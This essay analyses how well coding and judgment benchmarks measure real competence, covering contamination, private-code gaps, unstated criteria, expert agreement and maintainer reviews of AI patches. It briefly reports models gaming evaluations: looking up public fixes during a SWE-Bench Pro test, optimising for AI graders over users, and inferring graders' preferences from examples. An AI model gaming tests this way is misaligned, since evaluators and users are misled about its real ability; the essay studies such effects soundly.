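In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this for models whose training data is secret. They first asked a model to complete rare snippets from a project, since a model that can do so has probably trained on that project. They then checked whether the fix for each task was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. They counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete the snippets and the fix was still in the code.

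This left 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for most of the ten best entries on the leaderboard in October 2025. The entries scored 4 to 8 percentage points lower on those tasks than on the full benchmark. The best entry, the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

Part of this fall came from harder tasks rather than memorisation. Tasks estimated to take a person one to four hours made up 14% of the remaining tasks, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. If TRAE had solved each difficulty group at its usual rate, it would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks, so the harder mix accounts for more than half of its four-point fall. The largest fall among the ten was from 70.4% to 62.1%, and the harder mix explains about three of those eight points.

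Wu and colleagues stress that the effect was largest on the one-to-four-hour tasks, where scores fell by at least a fifth. But at most 25 of those tasks remained after the filtering. TRAE solved 19 of 42 before it and nine of 25 after it, a fall of nine percentage points that one more success would have cut to five.

The method can also miss contamination, for example when a model was trained on an older copy of a project that still contained the fix. Even a model trained on a fix may be unable to use it. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten entries failed although the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the models tried to repair the wrong part of the code.

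The effect has shrunk over time. GPT-4, released in 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, losing more than two fifths of its score, while the best entries with 2025 models lost between 5% and 15% of theirs. Wu and colleagues think this suggests newer models generalise better, which is compatible with OpenAI's concern. Once models can solve nearly all the clearly described tasks without help, memory matters for fewer tasks overall, but many of the remaining tasks may be ones that models fail because of an arbitrary criterion. Memory could then explain little of a score of 80% but much of the difference between 80% and 83%.

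### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Private code offers another comparison, because models are unlikely to have trained on it. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 private ones from the code of 18 startups. Deng and colleagues tested six model settings on both sets with a limit of 50 turns per task:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% |
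| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The public runs also had a cost limit of $2 per task, and Deng and colleagues do not give the limit for the private runs. Such limits make a large difference to scores. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Deng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks with 250 turns and no cost limit. Comparing that score with its 9.1% on the private tasks would give a gap of 34 points instead of 8.5.

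Newer models show the gap too. By September 2026, Deng and colleagues' company, Scale AI, had published scores for four of them on both sets, using the same scaffold. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% on public code to 43.4% on private code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 61.5% to 51.5%, and the earlier Muse Spark from 55.0% to 44.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 51.9% to 47.1%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.4 on private code. The private scores have margins of error of about six points, so that reversal may be due to chance.

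Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, and they may be right, since the two sets of tasks come from different projects and nobody has shown that they are equally hard. Models can also raise their public scores without memorisation by looking up public fixes on GitHub during a test, as one did on many tasks in the audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. OpenAI ran its probe on the public tasks and found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

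Deng and colleagues have held back another 858 tasks, which may allow a fairer comparison. They took these tasks from different open-source projects and describe them as mirroring the public set. The code should be about equally hard, so a model that did much worse on the held-back tasks would probably have benefited from exposure to the public ones. Deng and colleagues have not published any results for the held-back set.

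### Three sources of a good guess

A model can guess an unstated criterion correctly by using a memorised solution, knowledge of a field's conventions or common sense. GPT-5.2 needed a memorised solution, or something close to it, to produce edit_only. Knowing Python's conventions is enough to name a function in lower case with underscores, and common sense is enough to see that a button labelled "preview" shouldn't publish anything.

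Solving a task from memory is weak evidence of how a model will do on new work. GPT-5.2 could recall Django 4.1 only because the task came from the past, whereas a programmer who adds a parameter today can't look up release notes that haven't been written yet. Remembering old fixes does help with similar bugs elsewhere, and experienced engineers rely on it too, but testing that ability would require a new bug that resembles an old one.

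Memorised answers should still count in some tests of dangerous abilities. If a model has memorised a working attack on a common program, someone can use that attack against every computer that still runs the vulnerable version. Discounting the pass because the model had seen the attack before would understate the danger. The pass should be discounted only if the test was meant to show that the model can discover new attacks.

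There is a better case for counting knowledge of conventions as competence. Brand and Denain point out that people who ask for software changes often describe them vaguely and rely on the engineer's intuition and experience. On this view, a professional who knows what usually goes unsaid has learned part of the job, even if she never reasons it out. Brand and Denain also say that fewer tasks would count as flawed if reviewers allowed for experts' knowledge of a project's conventions. The developers who estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take also assumed an engineer already familiar with the code.

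Which conventions a model knows also matters. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Brand and Denain think models have probably learned its structure and style from training. That knowledge is useful to a company that builds its website with Django, but a company with private code needs a model that can pick up unfamiliar conventions from the files. The private part of SWE-Bench Pro and the disguised projects test this ability better. A model could do well on Django's own code but badly on both of these tests.

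If most people without medical training would meet a hidden criterion in a medical benchmark by using common sense, a pass is weak evidence that the model knows medicine. Benchmark designers could check this by giving the task to laypeople as well as doctors. A criterion that doctors meet and laypeople miss probably tests expertise, while one that both groups miss may be arbitrary.

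## Benchmarks built to score unstated expectations, and whether experts agree on them

Unstated criteria got into SWE-bench by accident, but some newer benchmarks include them on purpose, to test whether a model does what people expect without being told. Scores on these benchmarks are valid only if competent people share the expectations. Otherwise, they measure how well a model guesses the benchmark designers' preferences.

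The evidence that experts agree varies a lot among four such benchmarks. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives an agent chores on a simulated iPhone and checks for precautions and adjustments that the user never requested. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grades long research reports, partly on points that a well-informed reader would expect. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

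| Benchmark | How people checked the expectations | People's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Intelligence | Two experts reviewed each scenario, and approval had to be unanimous | Not reported | 48.3% of scenarios |
| ResearchRubrics | Two reviewers, one after the other, revised each author's criteria | Not reported | 67.7% of available points |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Three reviewers, one after the other, had to approve each question and answer | 93.1% | 53.6% of questions |
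| TASTE | Researchers rated the same proposals in separate groups | 77% (estimate) | 60% of pairs |

Reviewers' approval is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as in the audits, the reviewers have already seen the answer. To find out whether people share an expectation, researchers have to give them the task without telling them the expectation.

### Chores on a simulated phone

In one scenario from Implicit Intelligence, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can each wear one and listen to a podcast. To pass, the agent must connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio so that both people hear the full sound, centre the left-right volume balance, and leave the podcast playing. The user mentions neither mono audio nor the balance, but the agent can look up both in the phone's settings. It does not see the rules that govern the phone, including one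 that pauses the podcast when the audio switches to mono.

Anyone who has shared a pair of earphones might think of mono audio, but centring the balance is a more doubtful expectation. People with weaker hearing in one ear use the balance as an accessibility setting, and the scenario doesn't explain why this user has turned it far to the right. An agent fails if it leaves the balance alone for the sake of the user's hearing, but passes if it centres the balance and never restores it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter list among the common failures changing a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary, but the criteria for this scenario don't cover that.

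A pass can also be hard to interpret. In the run printed in the paper, the agent turned on mono audio, centred the balance and pressed play. It explained the last step only by saying that it would now start the podcast. It may have noticed that the podcast had paused, or it may press play at the end of any such job.

The 205 scenarios fall into four categories:

- Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios). A user at a medical appointment who asks for "Do Not Disturb" may still want calls from emergency contacts.
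- Catastrophic risk (56). A request to delete old documents to free up space does not cover active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy and security (46). Before forwarding an email thread to a new vendor, the agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility (33). Someone with impaired vision who wants help with video calls may need larger text.

Many people given the request about old documents would ask which ones to keep. The agent can't ask, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wanted to imitate assistants that work in the background.

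The results suggest that scores depend heavily on agents' habits. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, its successor GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have known so much less about phones than GPT-5, but it may have checked less before acting. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without first checking information such as the calendar or the current settings. The benchmark also doesn't pair scenarios where a precaution makes sense with ones where it doesn't, so an agent that takes every precaution could score well.

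### How selection affects the pass rate

The best pass rate of 48.3% comes from scenarios deliberately made hard, so it does not show that the best model mishandles half of ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a language model draft each scenario and a leading model attempt it. If the attempt succeeded, the drafting model used that attempt to make the scenario harder, for instance by adding a timing constraint or a verification step. This repeated until an attempt failed or the process reached a limit. An author then revised the scenario, and two experts checked that an agent could discover the requirements and that users in general would share them.

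A final filter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met all of its criteria and at least one met 70% of them or less. If five models each attempt every scenario once, each surviving scenario has between one and four passes. The average pass rate on those attempts must therefore lie between 20% and 80%, even if the models had passed 99% of all the scenarios drafted. The five models the paper names for this filter average 37% in the final results.

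This selection is reasonable for comparing models, since a scenario that every model passes doesn't help distinguish them, but it weakens the claim that the expectations are widely shared. Each time a model met the obvious expectation, the process added another, and the later additions are probably less obvious to people too. The only safeguard was the review by experts, who could see the criteria as they reviewed each scenario. Having iPhone owners carry out the requests without seeing the criteria would show which precautions people actually take.

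The pass rate is also strict, because an agent fails a scenario if it misses a single criterion. GPT-5.2-pro, which scored 48.3%, met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario.

### Common sense that people do share

Guo and colleagues used people instead of models as the main filter. One of their tasks is to judge whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, and another is to explain why a person in a video stops chasing a bus. They excluded tasks that required specialist knowledge, much as Chollet did for ARC, and tasks that a viewer could solve by looking more closely.

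Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, of which 522 survived three rounds of review. The first round removed two thirds, overwhelmingly because the picture already showed the answer or because the reviewers could not agree on a single answer. Guo and colleagues do not say how many tasks were removed for each reason. The second round removed 605 of the remaining 1,164 tasks (52%), while the third removed only 37 of the remaining 559. One reviewer's approval was therefore a poor predictor of another's, which matters for benchmarks that rely on only one or two reviewers.

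Twenty people then answered the tasks in their own words, as the models had to, and got 93.1% right. They were unsure about 63 of the tasks but still got 85.7% of those right. As with the human raters of CORE-100, the score is high partly because tasks on which people disagreed had already been removed. But answers in people's own words are unlikely to match by luck, so the result is good evidence that people share these expectations. When a model fails such a task, it is hard to argue that the model chose another reasonable reading.

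The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the picture or video it scored 6.6%, so guessing from the question alone earned little credit. The best result with software tools for inspecting the images was 59.3%, on a subset of 388 tasks.

Common sense accounts for only part of the gap between people and models. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction a person was facing. Another 41% involved something the picture did not show, such as a person's intention or an earlier event. The score therefore depends on both perception and inference, and a model could improve its score through better perception alone, without getting better at working out what people leave unsaid.

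Agreement among annotators also has limits as a standard. Answers to questions about what someone in a video feels or intends depend partly on culture, and Guo and colleagues warn that a narrow group of annotators can agree on an answer that other people would reject. They treat scores on those questions as measuring agreement with their annotators, not the truth about the people in the videos.

### What a research report should include

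Such consensus is rare in professional work. Sharma and colleagues wrote 101 research questions, on topics from business planning to history, with 20 to 43 grading criteria for each. Some criteria are explicit. If the user asks for a comparison of two products and a recommendation, the report must contain both. Other criteria are implicit and cover points that a well-informed person would expect without asking for them. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should probably mention side effects or costs.

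One person wrote each question and its criteria, a second suggested changes until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are skilled at designing tasks, not specialists in each question's subject, though they worked only on subjects they knew. Nobody independently wrote a second list of criteria, so there is no way to tell how many of one writer's implicit criteria another would have thought of.

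The agreement figures that Sharma and colleagues report cover only whether a report meets a given criterion. Two graders can agree that a report leaves out the cost of a treatment and still disagree about whether it needed to mention cost. The researchers compared the verdicts of nine people with those of language models on 303 reports, using macro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not met, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could also give partial credit.

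The best-known finding of the paper is that implicit reasoning and synthesis, which means connecting information from several sources, together account for 45–50% of failures. To get a category's share, Sharma and colleagues made this calculation for each task:

share = failed criteria in the category ÷ failed criteria in all categories

They then averaged the shares over the tasks that had at least one criterion in the category. The result depends on how many criteria of each kind the tasks have. If a report is graded on ten implicit criteria and two about references, and fails half of each, five of its six failures (83%) are implicit, although it did equally badly on both. Implicit criteria are among the most common in the benchmark, so they would make up a large share of the failures even if they were no harder than the rest.

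Sharma and colleagues sometimes call these shares "failure rates", and their discussion refers to "45-50% implicit criteria failures". The formula can't show what share of implicit criteria the systems fail, though a reader could easily take these phrases to mean that they fail half. Finding that share would require dividing the number of failed implicit criteria by the total number of implicit criteria.

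Most of the implicit criteria that the systems missed were also optional. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and only those weighted 4 or higher, or −4 or lower, are mandatory. The others cover details that improve an adequate report, or flaws that don't ruin it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the systems meet the basic unstated requirements and miss the finer points that distinguish professional work. Since the people who wrote the criteria considered these points optional, another expert might well have left them out on purpose.

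A system can also meet unstated criteria without identifying them, by including everything that anyone might want. Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues think this is partly because longer reports contain more real information, and their negative criteria penalise some irrelevant material. But a report that covers costs, side effects, history and alternatives will still satisfy more unstated criteria than a short one, even if its reader didn't want all of that.

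### When researchers barely agree

Baig and colleagues measured agreement among experts directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Comparing the two pairs shows whether researchers who have not spoken to each other prefer the same proposal.

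The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. It had been 59% among strongly confident researchers beforehand, but with about 70 comparisons in each group, that rise could be due to chance. Agreement rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other.

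The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, and the correct answer to each is the preference of one confident researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these answers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other models' scores could be explained by chance.

A simple calculation shows what 77% agreement implies. Suppose that the field has a shared standard and that each researcher's preference matches it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both match the standard or both depart from it:

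a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77, so a ≈ 0.87

A model that knew the shared standard perfectly would then match about 87% of the benchmark's answers. For the unfiltered preferences, with 53% agreement, the same calculation gives a perfect model a score of only about 62%, which would have looked scarcely better than Fable 5's score does now. The calculation assumes that the researchers are equally reliable, which the filtering for confidence makes doubtful, but it shows why Baig and colleagues had to discard most of their data.

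They also recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 32% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Differences in expectations and priorities therefore caused more disagreements than mistakes did. On questions where researchers differ in these ways, a model as competent as the researcher whose preference became the answer can still get the item wrong.

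The researchers may also have had too little time. They spent 90 minutes rating the answers to five questions and 60 minutes discussing them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings, but it would not have settled the disagreements about priorities.

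How much agreement a benchmark should require is unsettled. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes admitting an item to the main test only if at least three experts judge it and their agreement reaches 60%. The effect of this rule depends on how agreement is measured. If it means the share of experts who chose the most popular answer, the rule excludes nothing when three experts choose between two options, because at least two of them (67%) always choose the same one. If it means the share of pairs of experts who agree, a two-to-one split scores only 33% and the item is excluded.

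Experts and models should also see the same information. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 real research proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' assessments. Experts also judged 327 of the proposals from the text alone. If experts with only the proposal can't reproduce a label, a model's failure to do so is weak evidence about its judgment.

### A score below chance

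In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. It would be strange if a model that can solve research problems in mathematics had no opinion about research proposals. A model that had no opinion would get about half the pairs right, so one that scores reliably below half has a consistent preference opposite to the researchers'.

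The result may not be reliable, however. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses can easily score between 40% and 60%. A single proposal may also appear in as many as ten pairs, so if a model strongly disagrees with the researchers about one such proposal, its score can move by 11 percentage points.

If the preference is real, it could come from applying the wrong standard. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. The instruction was explicit, so the models did not have to guess this criterion. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, a difference of only about three pairs.

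The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also put models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and graded drafts over several rounds, and only the higher-graded ones went to the human researchers. This removed most proposals that a language model would rate as weak. The remaining differences were ones that people noticed but Opus's grading had missed, so models that grade similarly would have little basis for telling the proposals apart.

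Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives an explanation that would fit different standards. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but very bad at working out what a user wanted. A model that learned its taste from AI graders could well reject what human researchers like. But he is describing the model's general behaviour, and nobody has shown that this happened on TASTE.

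Agreement with experts can't establish whose judgment is better, so researchers need to know how the projects turn out. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research taste by the results of experiments, and the best model did better than the human experts. Its tasks differ from those in TASTE, so this does not show that Astra's preferences were right, but it does show that a low agreement score on one test is compatible with good predictions on another. Experiments can settle disagreements about whether a technique will work, but not about whether the problem was worth solving.

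Other evidence suggests that models that depart from human taste often do have worse ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. It adjusts for how closely the human papers match one another, so a model is not penalized merely because researchers work on different things. The models still fell well short. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which counts against the idea that the models had found opportunities people had overlooked. However, these experts presumably share their community's taste, and they were only predicting success.

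### Showing models the rubric or asking them to write it

If a model fails because it doesn't know what experts look for, giving it their rubric should help. Baig and colleagues tried this on five models and also gave them examples of the researchers' past preferences. The table shows how often each model agreed with the researchers.

| Model | No rubric | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
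| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |

The rubric raised the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by about 15 points, so some of their errors without it probably came from not having the criteria the researchers were given. The other three models gained at most five points, which could easily be chance in a benchmark this small. All five stayed below the estimated 77% for people even with the rubric, which can instruct a model to weigh importance and practicality but can't specify which problems are important.

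The examples had mixed effects. In their written explanations, models often used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. Baig and colleagues considered this a flawed shortcut and left examples out of the main test. A model that gained points this way would have learned about the graders rather than about research, like the programmer in the theory section who practised on the test-maker's exercises.

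Asking a model to write the rubric itself tests more directly whether it knows what experts will look for. Psychologists similarly ask job candidates what the assessors were rating. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to the same task and had experts write a list of criteria for each. Model-written rubrics were much less reliable than the experts' rubrics for judging which answer was better. The experts had to derive their criteria strictly from the instructions, so private preferences are a less likely explanation for the gap. It suggests that models missed or misjudged requirements that a careful reader could find.

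Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, in which the worse answer may look better on the surface, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. The result also dates from March 2026, and models have improved since. If experts write different rubrics, a model shouldn't be expected to match one expert's perfectly. The fairest comparison would be between a model's rubric and those that several experts wrote separately.

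*Rubricon* (2026) instead scores the same answers with an expert's rubric and a generated one, then checks whether both rank the answers in the same order. One of its sources is HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. This is a sensible way to test whether a generated rubric can replace an expensive one. It is less useful for testing whether the model identified the physicians' criteria, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. A rubric that rewards clear explanations might rank the answers correctly without mentioning the warning that the physicians cared about most.

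Models can also distort criteria that experts have written. Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase their rubrics, hoping to make them clearer, but agreement between model graders and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points.

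*OpenRubrics* (2025) trained a model to write better rubrics, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keeping only rubrics that favored the preferred answer. Such training should make a model better at anticipating what a grader wants. But if raters preferred longer answers, for example, rubrics that reward length would pass this filter along with rubrics that reward accuracy. Researchers could tell them apart by adding pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and checking which answer each rubric favors.

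## Studies of real work: whether scores predict usable results

If working out unstated criteria is part of doing a job well, a benchmark that leaves some criteria unstated should predict a model's usefulness better than one that states them all. Studies of job applicants found some signs of this. For models, most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can ask the people who run a project whether they would accept a model's code.

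### Passing the tests and being ready to use

Open-source projects receive new code as pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes that a maintainer reviews and either merges or sends back. Tests cover only part of what the maintainer looks at. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review, using 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

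Of the four that passed, one still had a fault in its main function. None of the four included adequate tests, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or type errors. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original maintainers had taken on average to do the tasks themselves.

Some of these faults involved stated criteria. The agent's prompt included an instruction to run any formatting checks the project had, yet three of the four solutions had formatting errors. The prompt had no instruction to document new functions, but the agent could have inferred that requirement from the rest of the code.

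In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR repeated the comparison with real maintainers and more models. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

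The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

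The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so chance in the human baseline can't account for the gap.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

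### Wrong behaviour and unwritten standards

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose a main reason: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two reasons concern wrong behaviour that the tests missed. The third covers wordy code and departures from the project's conventions, many of which a newcomer would have to learn from the existing code.

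The mix of reasons differed between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

One task from the 2025 study shows what a quality fault can look like. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. Its function passed the project's thorough tests and worked just like the human version. But the agent had added unnecessary checks and written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function that did this. Users wouldn't notice the difference, but the maintainers would have more code to look after.

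In another task, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each item in a list and then returns the list, while the human version returns nothing. The reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which was right, and the tests didn't check it. The agent's function also skipped gaps in the list, which the reviewer thought was closer to JavaScript's usual behaviour than the human version. METR did not count either difference as a fault, but a test based strictly on the human version could have failed the agent for both.

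### How much depends on the reviewer

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, although their own projects had once merged them. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks. Still, they thought the average human patch was about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they often disagreed with their predecessors about small things.

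Such disagreements don't account for the whole gap. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest may reflect the project's strict standards or the reviewer's own.

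The maintainers were choosing between accepting a patch and requesting changes. A human contributor who gets such a request normally makes the changes and tries again, and OpenAI notes that these exchanges are often long, but the models had only one attempt. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* therefore overstates the result when it reports that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged". METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompts would probably solve many of the quality problems.

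METR's method could also be unfair to models because it assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. OpenAI had reported a month earlier that many of SWE-bench Verified's hardest tasks have tests that reject valid solutions. When METR showed maintainers the 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task, though the patches were not a random sample. The two findings are compatible because a patch that fails over an arbitrary function name can have other faults too. Correcting for the one-in-27 rate barely changed METR's results.

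### What insiders know

People new to a project also struggle with what its maintainers leave unsaid. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave five recent issues from one of its own projects to outside contractors and to the project's maintainers. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

METR attributes such differences to context, meaning information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. For example, a maintainer may remember similar bugs and know where to look in the code and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

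Two of the issues suggest that context can affect speed and quality separately. One was an error message showing that a program couldn't find where to save a graph. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes could be merged without changes. The other issue was titled "Reweighting in bootstrapping", and its whole description was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping is a statistical method for estimating uncertainty.) A maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and scored 0.25 out of 1, which means the work needed minor changes before merging.

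OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, averaged 0.875 on the first issue and zero on the second. Two issues can't establish a pattern, but they show why the rule of imagining five competent developers should specify whether those developers know the project. Five maintainers might all meet a criterion that five equally skilled outsiders would miss. METR found that the models' results on these issues were consistent with its other benchmarks if it measured a task's length by the contractors' time. A model starting on an unfamiliar project is in much the same position as the contractors.

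Missing context may also help explain why high scores did not make early AI tools more useful to experts. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. According to a table of possible causes from the trial, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and reported that it did not use important tacit knowledge of their projects. The table also lists the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them.

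Scores on SWE-bench Verified could hardly have predicted this problem, because the benchmark's makers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions. Brand and Denain point out that some of the removed tasks might have been solvable with more context. The screening made the benchmark fairer but less like the work of engineers who get vague requests.

### A benchmark graded like a code review

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to capture maintainers' unwritten standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the benchmark's current version largely keeps.

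For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and decides which are blockers, meaning a solution must meet them to be merged. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score that also depends on lesser criteria such as style and readability. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others.

The model receives a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but not the list of criteria. In one task, it has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the older method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, but the maintainer required the whole warning to go through the new function, because a later change to LOG_WARNING would otherwise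 affect only the first line. A model could infer this criterion, since the instructions said to use the function for every warning. Whether a solution should lose all its marks for missing it is more debatable.

Lu and colleagues take several steps to keep out arbitrary criteria. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to a solution that uses other function names or error messages. Each task's author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and loosens the criteria if that solution fails. This check is useful, but the author already knows the criteria. Cognition's researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

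Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on unstated criteria. It has 43% more blockers per task and emphasises what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning conditions for correct behaviour that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the code. For instance, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

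| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

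These were the scores at release. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The new tasks leave more unsaid, but they are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and they come from a wider range of projects. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores in the last column and spread the models further apart.

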